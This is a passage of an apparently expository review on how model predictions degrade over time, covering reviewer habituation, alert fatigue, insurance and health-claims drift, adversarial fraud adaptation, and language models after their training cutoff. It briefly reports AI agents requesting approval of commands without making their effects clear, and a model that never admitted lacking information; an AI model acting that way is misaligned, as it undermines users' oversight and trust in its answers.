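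Reviewers may also become less demanding over months. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the earliest tenth of reviews to the latest. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute mainly to longer queues.

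The researchers favour the explanation that reviewers approved more out of habit as their workload grew, but they had no measure of the code's quality. The agents were updated during the study, so their code may have improved enough to justify some of the extra approvals and the shorter comments. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same months, which rules out reviewers becoming more lenient in general but is consistent with either habit or better code from the agents.

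Some people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval when they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session. In 31 reports, some of which are also among the 80, the agent asked the user to approve a command without making its effects clear. An insurer's reviewer who is told only that a claim is "unlike the training data" would be in a similar position to the users in those 31 reports.

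However, users can approve fewer actions by hand without supervising less. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to choose for themselves when to step in.

Hospitals have had this problem for longer. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* counted 101,492 drug allergy alerts in 2023, an average of 11 per patient. Staff overrode 98.9% of them. An override isn't necessarily a mistake, and in 42.8% of cases prescribers said they had noted the interaction and would take precautions. But staff overrode warnings about life-threatening reactions almost as often, 98.5% of the time.

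In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two common explanations for alert fatigue. Prescribers may have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they may pay less attention to an alert they have seen many times. According to *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, Ancker and colleagues found that attention to each alert fell as the number of alerts per visit rose. A novelty trigger that fires on every claim would create both conditions, because reviewers would get twenty times as many cases as they can handle, all flagged for the same reason.

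Ranking the alerts seems to help. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a hospital system in which the highest level of alert stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions it flagged, ordinary warnings stopped 54.2%, and reminders, which made up 42% of the alerts, stopped 1%. The levels differed in the kind of problem they flagged as well as in how forcefully they intervened, so the ranking can't explain all of the effect. The insurer can't assign such levels using a density-ratio trigger that scores every claim as infinitely unfamiliar.

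Sending fewer alerts can help as well. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical centre whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria. Alerts fell by 75%, and staff became more willing to accept them.

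People can keep responding to an alert for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* followed warnings about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them break the drugs down slowly. There were only about 600 of these alerts in each of the last two years, and each was tied to a known risk for that patient. Prescribers accepted 60% of the alerts in both 2020 and 2024.

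## Which changes over time make a model's predictions worse?

The painkiller alerts kept prescribers' attention for years, probably because each one pointed to a known risk. If the insurer wants alerts like that, it has to know which changes make its model more likely to be wrong. Whether a claim looks new is a separate matter, so there are four possible combinations:

| | Error rate stays about the same | Error rate rises |
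|---|---|---|
| **Claims look familiar** | Hail damage to a car roof, at the usual price | Flood damage, after a court strikes down the flood exclusion |
| **Claims look new** | A cracked windscreen on a car launched last month | A battery fire of a kind that never occurred in the training data |

A novelty trigger sends the claims in the bottom row to a reviewer and leaves those in the top row to the model. The reviewer therefore checks the windscreen claim unnecessarily, while the model refuses a flood claim that the insurer now has to pay. A rule based on the model's confidence won't catch the flood claim either, because the ruling didn't change that confidence. If the inputs include the date, even the hail claim looks new, and the trigger sends all four claims to a reviewer.

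The table doesn't show how common each combination is. Most of the evidence comes from studies that train a model on data from one period and test it on data from a later one.

### A thousand prediction tasks in health insurance

The largest of these studies, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023), also uses insurance claims, with records from more than 1.6 million patients, mostly in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Its models used about 15,000 features, most of them from a patient's last 30 days, to predict 242 outcomes over the next three months: 100 first diagnoses, 100 abnormal laboratory results and 42 groups of medical procedures. One outcome in one year counts as a task, and the study has 1,010 tasks between 2015 and 2020.

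For each task, Ji and colleagues trained one model on the previous year's data and another on the current year's. They tested both on patients from the current year whom neither model had seen. A task counts as shifted if

AUC of the new model − AUC of the old model > 0.01

and if the difference is too large to be a likely result of chance. The AUC here measures how well a model ranks patients who will have the outcome above those who won't. Ji and colleagues also corrected for the number of tests, so that only about 5% of the tasks they flagged should be false positives.

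Comparing an old model's score this year with its score last year can mislead in both directions. The 2017 model for slow blood clotting did worse in 2018 than in 2017, but a model trained on 2018 data did no better, so the old one wasn't out of date. The 2019 model for colonoscopies scored higher in 2020 than in 2019, but a model trained on 2020 data scored much higher still. Comparing the old model's scores across years flagged 72 tasks, and comparing the old model with a new one flagged 98. Only 37 tasks were flagged by both tests.

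Those 98 tasks are 9.7% of the total. They are very unevenly spread over the years:

| Outcome | Shifted tasks before 2020 | Shifted tasks in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnoses | 2 of 200 | 33 of 100 |
| Procedures | 2 of 168 | 10 of 42 |
| Abnormal laboratory results | 32 of 400 | 19 of 100 |
| All | 36 of 768 (5%) | 62 of 242 (26%) |

Before the pandemic, a model that was a year out of date was usually about as good as a new one. But the test covers only one year of ageing, and small losses may add up over several years. Many of the models were also weak to begin with. Their average AUC for five common diagnoses was 0.67, which is only a little better than chance, so their performance had little room to fall.

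### Three causes in the insurance records

Ji and colleagues traced some of the losses to their causes, including a change in payment rules. They report that Medicare stopped reimbursing inpatient consultations in March 2018. Among patients with Medicare plans, the share who had such a consultation within three months fell from 1.3% in 2018 to 0.4% in 2019. The share stayed at 0.4% among patients with other plans, which makes the rule change a convincing explanation for the drop.

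The models' inputs didn't include Medicare coverage, but the models had learned that patients with heart failure often received these consultations. The share of those patients who received one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%. Heart failure itself was about as common as before, at 0.29% of cases in 2018 and 0.32% in 2019. That is a density ratio of 1.1, which would not set off any novelty trigger, even though the right answers for these familiar inputs had changed.

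A similar change affected nursing care in 2016. Patients who had left a nursing facility in the previous 30 days made up 0.04% of cases in both years, but the share who later received nursing care rose from 16% to 55%. Ji and colleagues suggest that new penalties for hospitals whose patients return too soon may have contributed.

Neither case was easy to fix. Ji and colleagues tried scaling down the old consultation model's predictions for patients with heart failure or narrowed arteries to match the new frequencies. The AUC fell from 0.741 to 0.712, while a model trained on the new year's data reached 0.760. Leaving out the features whose meaning had changed gave an even lower AUC of 0.705.

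Another cause was a change in measurement. Laboratories use a formula to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood, and many of them switched to a different one between 2017 and 2018. Each formula has its own code in the records, so if the old model predicted a low result under the old code and the laboratory recorded a low result under the new code, the prediction counted as wrong. The test flagged four of the six kidney outcomes in 2018. When Ji and colleagues combined all six into one, the 2017 and 2018 models both reached an AUC of about 0.91 on 2018 data, which showed that the old model predicted kidney function as well as the new one.

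This kind of change may explain much of the loss before 2020, since 32 of the 36 shifted tasks were laboratory results. But Ji and colleagues attribute only some of them to recording. They also cite two studies of hospital records. Otles and colleagues (2021) attributed a model's decline partly to changes in infrastructure, and Nestor and colleagues (2019) found that models' performance declined less over time when experts had grouped the raw entries into clinical concepts. If the insurer's software splits "water damage" into "burst pipe" and "flood", the insurer could similarly map the new codes back to the old one.

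The third cause was the pandemic, which altered the frequency of 781 features between 2019 and 2020. Patients visited doctors less often and had more consultations by telephone or video. Claims for diabetes fell while prescriptions for metformin, a diabetes drug, rose. Patients evidently still had diabetes but weren't seeing a doctor about it, so the lack of a recent diagnosis was weaker evidence that a patient didn't have the disease than it had been in 2019. A novelty trigger would not flag a patient with few recent entries, because healthy patients' records had always looked like that.

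The share of patients with a new headache diagnosis stayed at about 0.51%, but a model trained on 2019 data to predict these diagnoses had an AUC of 0.616 on 2020 data, against 0.634 for one trained on 2020 data. Weighting the 2019 data by the density ratio lowered the older model's AUC slightly, to 0.611. Giving both models a full year of each patient's history instead of 30 days raised the AUCs to 0.678 for the 2019 model and 0.692 for the 2020 model. The 2020 model was still better, but the 2019 model with a year of history did better than the 2020 model with 30 days.

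The pandemic also disrupted a model that the University of Michigan Hospital used daily to warn of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. According to Ji and colleagues, the model began to raise false alerts in April 2020 because the hospital's patients had changed, and the hospital had to turn it off.

### Do 93% of tasks contain an affected group?

An average over all patients can hide a large loss in a small group, as it did for patients with heart failure. Ji and colleagues therefore searched every task for such a group. They marked each case where the new model's prediction was closer to the true outcome than the old model's, then trained a decision tree to predict these marks. The cases the tree selected formed the group. They then compared the two models on held-out patients in these groups and found a significant loss in 93.0% of tasks.

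Testing on held-out patients usually keeps a search from mistaking noise for a pattern. Here it may not, because the decision tree receives the true outcome of each case as well as its features, including for the held-out patients. Suppose the insurer compares two models that are equally good and differ only by chance:

| Claim | Right answer | Old model's score | New model's score | In the group? |
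|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | valid | 0.70 | 0.72 | yes |
| B | invalid | 0.71 | 0.69 | yes |
| C | valid | 0.72 | 0.70 | no |
| D | invalid | 0.69 | 0.71 | no |

Four pairs each contain one valid and one invalid claim, and each model ranks three of them correctly. The old model gets A and B wrong, while the new model gets C and D wrong. The search selects A and B, so only the new model is right on the selected pair.

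The same thing happens with any number of claims. An ideal search selects the valid claims that the new model scores higher than the old one, and the invalid claims that it scores lower. Within that group, switching to the new model raises every valid claim's score relative to every invalid claim's, so the new model can't rank them worse than the old one. A program given the right answers can find such a group in fresh data too, even if nothing has changed between the two years. This is an inference from the method, not something Ji and colleagues report.

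Ji and colleagues' own comparisons give some reason to doubt the 93.0%. On five common diagnoses, they found 14 affected groups in 15 tasks using decision trees, but none using logistic regressions or random forests. They chose decision trees partly because these turned up the most groups. In support of the result, they found for one outcome that models from different years differed more than two models trained on different parts of the same year's data. But they don't report running the whole search on two models from the same year. If that also turned up affected groups in most tasks, the 93.0% would mean very little. For now, the 9.7% is much better evidence.

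A deferral rule couldn't use these groups in any case. Ji and colleagues give the example of a country that starts cancer screening at 45 instead of 50. The affected group is patients between 45 and 50 who turn out to have cancer. A patient's age is available when the rule is applied, but the diagnosis is not.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) defines groups by the inputs alone. Its test requires an expert to set a minimum group size and a minimum loss in performance in advance, because alarms about negligible shifts lead to alarm fatigue. The insurer might look only for groups that make up at least 1% of claims and whose error rate has risen by at least five percentage points.

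### Dividing a loss between changed inputs and changed answers

If the error rate rises, the insurer would like to know whether it is receiving harder claims or whether the right answers have changed. Let r(x) be the model's error rate on claims like x. Singh and colleagues write the rise as

R_deploy − R_train = ( E_deploy[r_train(x)] − E_train[r_train(x)] ) + E_deploy[ r_deploy(x) − r_train(x) ]

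The first bracket is the effect of a change in the mix of claims, keeping the error rate for each kind of claim at its old value. The last term is the effect of changes in the answers.

In the insurer example, injury claims rise from 10% to 30% of the total. The model gets 13% of injury claims and 3% of other claims wrong, so the changed mix alone raises the overall error rate from 4% to 6%. If a court ruling also raises the error rate on other claims from 3% to 5%, the overall rate becomes 0.3 × 13% + 0.7 × 5% = 7.4%. In this calculation, the changed mix accounts for 2.0 of the 3.4 additional percentage points, and the answers changed by the ruling account for 1.4.

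The division depends on the order, however. If the insurer applies the ruling first and the new mix second, changed answers account for 1.8 points and the mix for 1.6. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) avoids this by comparing the two error rates on a shared distribution, which contains only inputs that occur in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p_train(x) · p_deploy(x) / ( p_train(x) + p_deploy(x) )

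In the example, 16% of this shared distribution is injury claims, and each cause accounts for about 1.7 points.

This method has the same weakness as the density ratio. If the inputs include the date, no input occurs in both periods, so s(x) is zero everywhere and the loss can't be divided. The insurer has to remove the date first. Even then, battery fires fall outside the shared distribution, so the method attributes their errors to changed inputs, just as it does errors from an ordinary change in mix.

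Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied the method to American census data and traffic records. They found 169 pairs of datasets in which a model lost more than eight percentage points of accuracy when it moved from one to the other. In 87% of these pairs, changed answers accounted for more than half of the loss.

Nearly all of these comparisons are between places, so the 87% can't be used as a figure for changes over time, or as evidence that a novelty trigger would miss most of the harmful ones. In one of them, a model that predicts incomes lost 10.3 points when it moved from California to Puerto Rico, and changed answers accounted for 89% of the loss. The comparison over time that Liu and colleagues show in detail had the opposite result. A model of public health insurance coverage lost 6.4 points between 2010 and 2017, and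 changed answers accounted for only 13% of the loss. This is only one pair of years, but Liu and colleagues also remark that changed inputs were prominent only in their comparisons over time.

Whether the right answers appear to have changed also depends on which features the model has. When Liu and colleagues added English proficiency to the income model, its loss in Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. The relation between income and the other features had differed between the two places largely because that feature was missing. The insurer may likewise find that an apparent change in the right answers comes from something it did not record.

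If only the mix of claims changes, the model is no worse on any given claim, but it receives more of the claims it tends to get wrong. If its confidence was a good guide to its errors on each kind of claim, Chow's rule will still defer the right claims, though perhaps more of them than the reviewers have time for. If the right answers change, however, the model's confidence can be wrong on claims it used to handle easily.

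### Photos, satellite images, hospital records and headlines

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, compared a wider range of data than insurance and census tables. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, using five datasets for six tasks (the hospital records were used for two). They report that scores dropped by 20% on average. The scores measure accuracy, except for predictions of deaths in hospital, where they are AUCs.

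| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop | Later years, after training on all years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling boys from girls in school yearbook photos | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 | 94.6 |
| Naming the land use in satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 | 57.8 |
| Predicting return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 | 57.2 |
| Predicting death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 | 91.0 |
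| Sorting news headlines by topic | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 | 78.1 |
| Sorting research preprints by field from their titles | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 | 52.1 |

Scores on the satellite images barely changed. The six drops in performance average 11.5 points, or about 15% of the original scores, which is less than the 20% in the paper's summary. They can't be used to estimate how often the passage of time makes predictions worse, because Yao and colleagues only included datasets on which performance fell substantially.

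They showed that drops of this size occur in ordinary data and are hard to prevent. They tried 13 training methods, several of them designed to cope with changing data, and none was consistently better than standard training. In the preprint data, the correct answers for some familiar inputs also changed. Titles about attacks on neural networks used to fall under computer security, but more and more of them came to fall under machine learning.

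Errors don't always increase with time. Models trained on the yearbook photos up to 1970 did better on photos from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986. A trigger based on how long after 1970 a photo was taken would have rated the easier photos as riskier.

Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Tracking Adaptation Time*, object that such drops mix two things. The model may be out of date, or the later data may simply be harder for any model. In the yearbook photos, for example, the features that separate boys from girls overlap more and more over the decades. Iovine and colleagues therefore compare an old model with one trained on the period of the test:

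g(t, τ) = A(t, τ) / A(τ, τ)

where A(t, τ) is the accuracy in year τ of a model trained on year t. A value of 1 means that retraining would gain nothing.

Models trained on yearbook photos from around 1970 were about 99% accurate on photos from the same period and 77% accurate on later ones. On the later photos, they were about 90% as accurate as retrained models, so a retrained model would have reached about 86%. By this estimate, about 13 of the 22 percentage points lost came from the later photos being harder, and 9 came from the model's age.

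Iovine and colleagues found that a yearbook model with standard training was 97% as accurate as a retrained model, averaged over all years. On satellite images the figure was only 75%, although accuracy on these images had barely changed in Wild-Time. The two satellite results aren't directly comparable, because Iovine and colleagues trained each model on a single year, and their satellite models were right only about a third of the time. They tested only these two datasets.

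The last column of the Wild-Time table offers a rough check on whether the later data were simply harder. It gives scores on the same later data for models trained on all years, which should also do badly if the data were harder. On five of the six tasks, these models recovered most of the loss, so the old models' age was the main problem. On hospital readmission, the model trained on all years did even worse than the old one, so Iovine and colleagues' objection probably applies there.

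Retraining helps the insurer if the model is out of date but not if the claims have become harder. A reviewer may be able to help in both cases, so a deferral rule should defer claims the model is likely to get wrong, whatever the cause.

A drop can also look larger than it is because the starting figure was too optimistic. *Wild-Time*'s figures for the training years come from cases held out of those same years. *Beyond IID* (2026) illustrates the problem with two analysts who have the same transaction records. One looks for fraud among past transactions and can fairly test a model on a random sample of them. The other wants to stop fraud in new transactions and has to test on later ones, because a random sample would make the model look better than it will be in use. If the insurer measured its 4% error rate on random claims from the three training years, the rate may be higher from the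 first day of deployment, even if nothing has changed that week.

For a long time, most benchmarks for tabular data used random samples. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) reports the argument that all tabular data are inherently temporal and that tests should therefore split them by time, especially in industry. The TabReD benchmark introduced such tests for deep learning on tables, and *Beyond IID* builds on it with 142 datasets, some split by time. But these benchmarks mainly compare kinds of models, so they are less useful for measuring how much a model's predictions worsen as it ages.

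### Adversaries who adapt

In all of these studies, the world changed for reasons unrelated to the model, but fraudsters, spammers and malware writers change their behaviour in response to it. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, list three properties of this adversarial drift: only the malicious cases change, the change depends on the model in use, and the change matters only if it makes that model perform worse. The third property makes adversarial drift harmful by definition.

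Change caused by an attacker can also be hard to notice. Sethi and Kantardzic describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the model's inner workings. The attacker submits trial cases, notes which the model accepts as legitimate, and produces many variations on those. A fraud ring could do this with an insurer. It might file a few small windscreen claims at different prices, learn that the model approves any claim below €800 without a review, and then file hundreds at €750, each of which would look like an ordinary windscreen claim.

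In the worst case, the attacker imitates legitimate cases so well that no model could distinguish the fakes using the available features. Retraining then doesn't help, and the defender has to collect new information, such as photos of the broken glass. Sethi and Kantardzic suggest that a defender may do better with a model that is slightly easier to evade if this keeps the attacks detectable.

However, they tested their ideas on attacks they simulated using cybersecurity datasets. An attack designed to deceive a model will usually succeed in a simulation, so these tests don't show how often or how quickly real attackers adapt. The malware detector described earlier is a partial counterexample, because it ranked files almost perfectly throughout its test. Malware authors either didn't adapt to it in that time or tried and failed.

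### Ranking the changes by evidence of harm

The table ranks six kinds of change by how strong the evidence is that they make predictions worse.

| Rank | Kind of change | Main evidence | Do the affected cases look new? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changed rules or labels | Consultations after Medicare stopped paying for them | Usually not |
| 2 | Changed measurement | Kidney results after a change of formula | Only if the change affects the inputs |
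| 3 | New categories | Unsafe conversations of a kind missing from training | Often |
| 4 | Adapting adversaries | Simulated attacks | Often not |
| 5 | Changed mix | Health coverage from 2010 to 2017 | Not one by one |
| 6 | Bare time markers | None | Yes, all of them |

Changed rules rank first because the harm follows from the definition and Ji and colleagues also observed it in a comparison with patients on other insurance plans. The case for changed measurement is nearly as strong, since undoing the change removed the loss. It ranks lower because some of the measured loss did not reflect worse predictions, as the old kidney model was still right about the patients.

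Models do much worse on new categories, but the evidence linking these drops to time is weaker. Feng and colleagues' guard model caught a far smaller share of unsafe conversations of new kinds than of familiar ones, but the kinds were new because the researchers had left them out of the training data. Yao and colleagues offer some evidence from data that did change over time. They trained a model to predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins, a task where new proteins and new classes of compounds keep appearing. On data from 2017 to 2020, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.72 when the model was trained on all years and 0.36 when it was trained only on data up to 2016. They left this dataset out of *Wild-Time* because the drop was sudden and they wanted gradual ones.

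Adversaries would rank near the top by definition alone, because they try to make the model's predictions wrong. They rank lower here more because field evidence is lacking than because anything suggests they are harmless. An insurer that knows of organised fraud should worry about them more than their rank suggests.

A changed mix can make predictions worse, as it did during the pandemic, but it can also make them better. If injury claims fell from 10% to 5% of the total, the insurer's error rate would drop from 4% to 3.5%. The size and direction of the effect depend on which claims become more common.

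Bare time markers come last, because a later date on an otherwise identical claim doesn't change the right answer unless something else has changed too. In Ji and colleagues' study, every patient record in the test came from a later year than the old model's training data. For the years before the pandemic, they detected no loss in 364 of the 368 tasks that involved diagnoses or procedures. A rule that deferred based on the date would have deferred every case in those tasks.

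## Do language models judge worse after their training cutoff?

In the insurance records, a later date on its own seldom did detectable harm to a classifier. A language model might be different, because it learned from text about a particular stretch of history, and the letters it reads can show that history has moved on. Suppose the insurer now uses a language model to read claimants' letters, and its training cutoff is day 1,095. A letter from day 1,400 can cause trouble in four ways:

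- It may depend on a fact that the model never saw or that has since changed, such as who owns a chain of garages.
- It may use a word or a name that didn't exist before the cutoff.
- It may fall under a rule that has changed.
- It may carry a later date and otherwise be just like the letters in the training data.

A novelty trigger could react to any of these, whether or not the model is more likely to be wrong.

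### What a fall in accuracy measures

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, built a benchmark called FreshBench to measure the decline directly. In its first part, a model reads fresh text from sources such as BBC news and Wikipedia. The score is the average surprise per character,

BPC = − (1 / number of characters) · Σ log₂ P(token | the tokens before it)

and a higher value means that the text was harder for the model to predict. On BBC news the value rose over time. On Wikipedia it stayed flat. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-4o classify about 500 texts from each source. It put 92% of the BBC texts down as recent matters and 98% of the Wikipedia texts as historical ones. A Wikipedia article on the history of India can be new without containing anything new. On scientific papers the surprise even dropped sharply around March 2024, and the researchers suspect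 that people had begun to write more like language models.

Surprise doesn't measure error, so FreshBench also has models answer forecasting questions. One question is what the US president's approval rating will be on a given day in June 2024, with a list of ranges to choose from. GPT-4o got 62% of the questions right if they closed before its release and 39% if they closed in July or August 2024. Nearly all the other models also did significantly worse in at least some periods after their release.

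For the GPT-4 versions, the data look more like a single drop at release than the steady decline expected of a model going out of date. The June 2023 version scored 60% on questions from before its release, 39% in its first two months and 36% more than a year later. In between, its scores ranged from 35% to 48%. In July and August 2024, the newer GPT-4o scored 39%, no better than a GPT-4 version from the previous November, which scored 43%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an exception, as its score fell from 63% to 48% and then to 23%.

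We would expect a sudden drop at release if the task changed at that point. The model may have seen the answer to a question that closed long before its release, but it has to forecast the answer to one that closed afterwards, which is hard for anyone. The insurer's reviewers couldn't know next month's approval rating either. So the drop shows that the model lost the advantage of memory, not necessarily that its judgment got worse. Zhu, Chen and colleagues also found that accuracy was already declining on questions from the last 20 months before release, compared with older ones. Part of this decline may be an artefact, because they count the release date as the cutoff and training data end earlier than that.

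### The same papers, two kinds of question

Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, separated memory from ability by asking two kinds of question about the same scientific papers. They collected mathematics and physics papers from May 2023 to June 2025, a period that includes at least six months before and after the cutoff of every model they tested. A language model used the theorems in these papers to write 1,643 problems that take more than five steps to solve and have a single correct answer. For some of the papers, they also blanked out five meaningful terms in the abstract and asked models to fill them in.

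Eight models did slightly better on the multi-step problems when the papers were from after their cutoff, but accuracy on the blanks fell after the cutoff. The researchers then had a model reword dated multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, keeping the answers the same.

| Questions | Models | Change in accuracy after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step problems based on papers | 8 | +2.2 on average |
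| Blanks in abstracts of the same papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | +2.8 to −5.0 |

They repeated the test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems on which earlier work had found a clear fall in performance after the cutoff. The clear fall disappeared when a model rewrote the problem statements in a way that kept the old solutions valid.

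The likely explanation is that models remember wording. Zhang and colleagues took 40 papers known to be in the public training data of OLMo 2 and estimated which documents had most influenced each of the model's answers. The source paper ranked first among 10,000 documents 77.5% of the time for fill-in-the-blank questions, but 17.5% of the time for multi-step problems. Questions that repeat a paper's wording therefore give the model an advantage on old papers that it doesn't have on papers published after the cutoff.

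The rise of 2.2 points shouldn't be taken as evidence that models improve after their cutoff. The researchers can't explain it and suggest that later papers may contain easier theorems. The average also rests on 16 results that share two sets of questions, so it is less certain than its confidence interval (0.6 to 3.8 points) implies. Because theorems stay true over time, the experiment shows only that multi-step reasoning doesn't decline after the cutoff when the question contains everything the model needs. It doesn't test questions whose answers depend on recent events. Rewording helped less with those, and GPT-4o mini still lost 5.0 points on the reworded Wikipedia questions.

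If the insurer tested its model on letters from the training data, the same bonus would inflate its score on old letters, and the drop on new letters would look like ageing.

### Answer keys that go out of date

The answer key may also be wrong even when the questions are sound. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five popular tests of factual knowledge against current web sources. Depending on the test, the key was outdated for between 24% and 64% of the questions whose answers change over time. One question in BoolQ asks whether people have to pay to use ITV Hub, a British streaming service. The key's answer is yes, but viewers can now watch free with advertisements, so a model that gives the current answer is marked wrong.

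How much this matters is in dispute. One of the paper's reviewers multiplied the share of time-sensitive questions by the share of those with outdated answers, and found that only 0.8% to 8.8% of each test was affected. The authors replied that the time-sensitive questions are the ones that matter here. On those in BoolQ, grading by the answer key was wrong 8% to 24% of the time. Both figures are right. Outdated answers to a few percent of the questions will hardly change a model's overall score, but they can distort a comparison over time. The check also relied mostly on language models, with little human verification.

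Outdated answer keys lower the scores of up-to-date models and raise those of outdated ones, so an old model can seem to age better than it does. The insurer would make this mistake if it used flood claims decided before the court's ruling to test a model updated to reflect that ruling, because the test would count every correct approval as an error.

"Later means worse" is a poor summary of these results. Measured performance can fall because the model hasn't memorized the wording of newer questions, because answering them now requires a forecast, or because the model really does know less. An outdated answer key can also hide or exaggerate the fall. Finding out which errors are real requires examining the four kinds of change separately.

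### Outdated facts, and facts the model knows but doesn't use

*EvolveBench* (Zhu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on facts that change, such as who leads a country or company and which club an athlete plays for. The facts run to the end of 2024. GPT-4o had the best average over all the tasks, at 79.4%, but it was right 72% of the time when simply asked who held a post on a given date. Accuracy depended heavily on how well a topic is documented. Seven models averaged 80% on heads of state and 26% on organisations. Much of what a model doesn't know is therefore old but obscure, and a deferral rule based on newness will miss it.

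EvolveBench also tested models on prompts containing a true paragraph from the wrong time. For instance, the question is who was US president in July 2007, and the paragraph describes the election of November 2024. Across five models, such later paragraphs lowered scores by an average of 47.7%, while outdated paragraphs attached to questions about the present lowered them by 18.2%. Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, gave the answer in the misplaced paragraph 78% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 3% of the time. The error comes from a mismatch between the date of the question and the date of the information, so newer information can cause it too. The insurer could cause this error by giving its model the current policy terms along with a claim for damage on day 900.

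Those models are now old. A much more recent test uses an event that changed thousands of facts at once. On 1 July 2025, Vietnam merged its 63 provinces into 34, abolished its districts and replaced about 10,000 communes and wards with 3,321. In *ViAdminShift*, Phan and Nguyen (2026) asked 67 models, including GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, which province an old address is in. They counted a model as knowing the reform if it named the new province at least half the time when the question mentioned the 2025 reorganisation, and at least 20 models met that threshold.

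Fourteen of those 20 models rarely used this knowledge. When a question about an old address included no date, they gave the new province alone at most 11% of the time. Adding "as of" and a recent month to the question raised this to as much as 100%, depending on the model. The position of the date also mattered. In a follow-up on 80 addresses, 12 models answered without step-by-step reasoning, with today's date in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's question). Ten of them still gave only the old province 68% to 100% of the time. When models reasoned first and the date was in the question, seven out of eight never gave only the old province. These results come from single runs, and the researchers planned the follow-up after seeing the first results.

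A claims system in Vietnam would make these mistakes on addresses so familiar, after years of use, that no novelty trigger would react to them. The date would have helped the model, so an insurer that strips dates from its letters to keep the trigger from firing could cause the errors the trigger is supposed to catch. That is another reason to mask dates only in the trigger's copy.

### New words and names

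There is less evidence on new vocabulary. The main result comes second-hand from *YourBench* (2025), which cites a 2024 dataset of newly coined terms. Accuracy on that dataset dropped by 20% or more for concepts that arose long after a model's cutoff. But a new term usually arrives with a new thing, and the drop doesn't show which of the two the model failed on. A model may have no trouble with a letter that uses a new term, such as "battery blanket", and explains what it means.

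The Vietnamese reform offers some newer evidence because it gave many wards new names. When the question mentioned the reform, Claude Opus 5.5 named the new ward for 65% of old ones and GPT-6 for 40%, although both could name the successor of every abolished province. Other models, including DeepSeek's and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave the correct new province for at least 68% of the affected wards but the correct new name for at most 4%. The models may do badly on ward names because few texts mention any one ward. Still, even if a model has some information about a change, it can't be relied on to get the details right.

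### Supplying the new rule in the prompt

A model that gives a wrong answer about a changed rule may never have seen the new rule, or it may have reasoned badly. Putting the new rule in the prompt distinguishes these two causes. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) did this with German law in *Asking For An Old Friend*. They wrote 115 questions about provisions that changed after November 2024, chosen so that the old version gives the wrong answer, and had legal experts check them. In one, a tenant emails an objection to a notice of termination in February 2025. Such an objection needed a handwritten signature until the end of 2024, but an email has been enough since then.

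In the assisted runs, the system took the date of the events from the question, discarded every version of a provision that was not in force on that date, and gave the model the most relevant of the rest. The table shows the share of answers that received full marks from an automated judge, whose scores agreed well with a legal expert's.

| | ChatGPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outcome, unaided | 40% | 24% |
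| Correct outcome, with web search | 47% | 63% |
| Correct outcome, with the law in force | 83% | 83–87% |
| Correct reasoning, unaided | 0% | 0% |
| Correct reasoning, with the law in force | 46–50% | 50–51% |

Most of the wrong outcomes came from lack of knowledge, since supplying the law removed them. Even the unaided 40% overstates what the model knew, because many of the questions have only two possible answers, so guessing would get about half of those right, and none of ChatGPT-5.1's correct outcomes came with fully correct reasoning. The instructions told models to say when they lacked the information to answer, but ChatGPT-5.1 never did, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so 22 times. A rule that defers only when the model expresses uncertainty would have missed nearly all of these errors.

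About half the assisted answers still had some flaw in the reasoning. Poor judgment explains part of that, and so presumably do cases where the search picked the wrong provisions. To test whether models reason worse about new law than about old, Prior and colleagues also wrote 113 questions in which the events took place before an amendment, so the superseded version applies. In one, a police officer orders a blood test in March 2017 without asking a judge, five months before a new rule allowed it. With the right law supplied, ChatGPT-5.2 reached a correct outcome on 73% of these questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on 79–81%, no better than the older models had done on the newer law. The comparison is rough because the questions and models differ, but it gives no sign that models judge worse on rules from after their cutoff.

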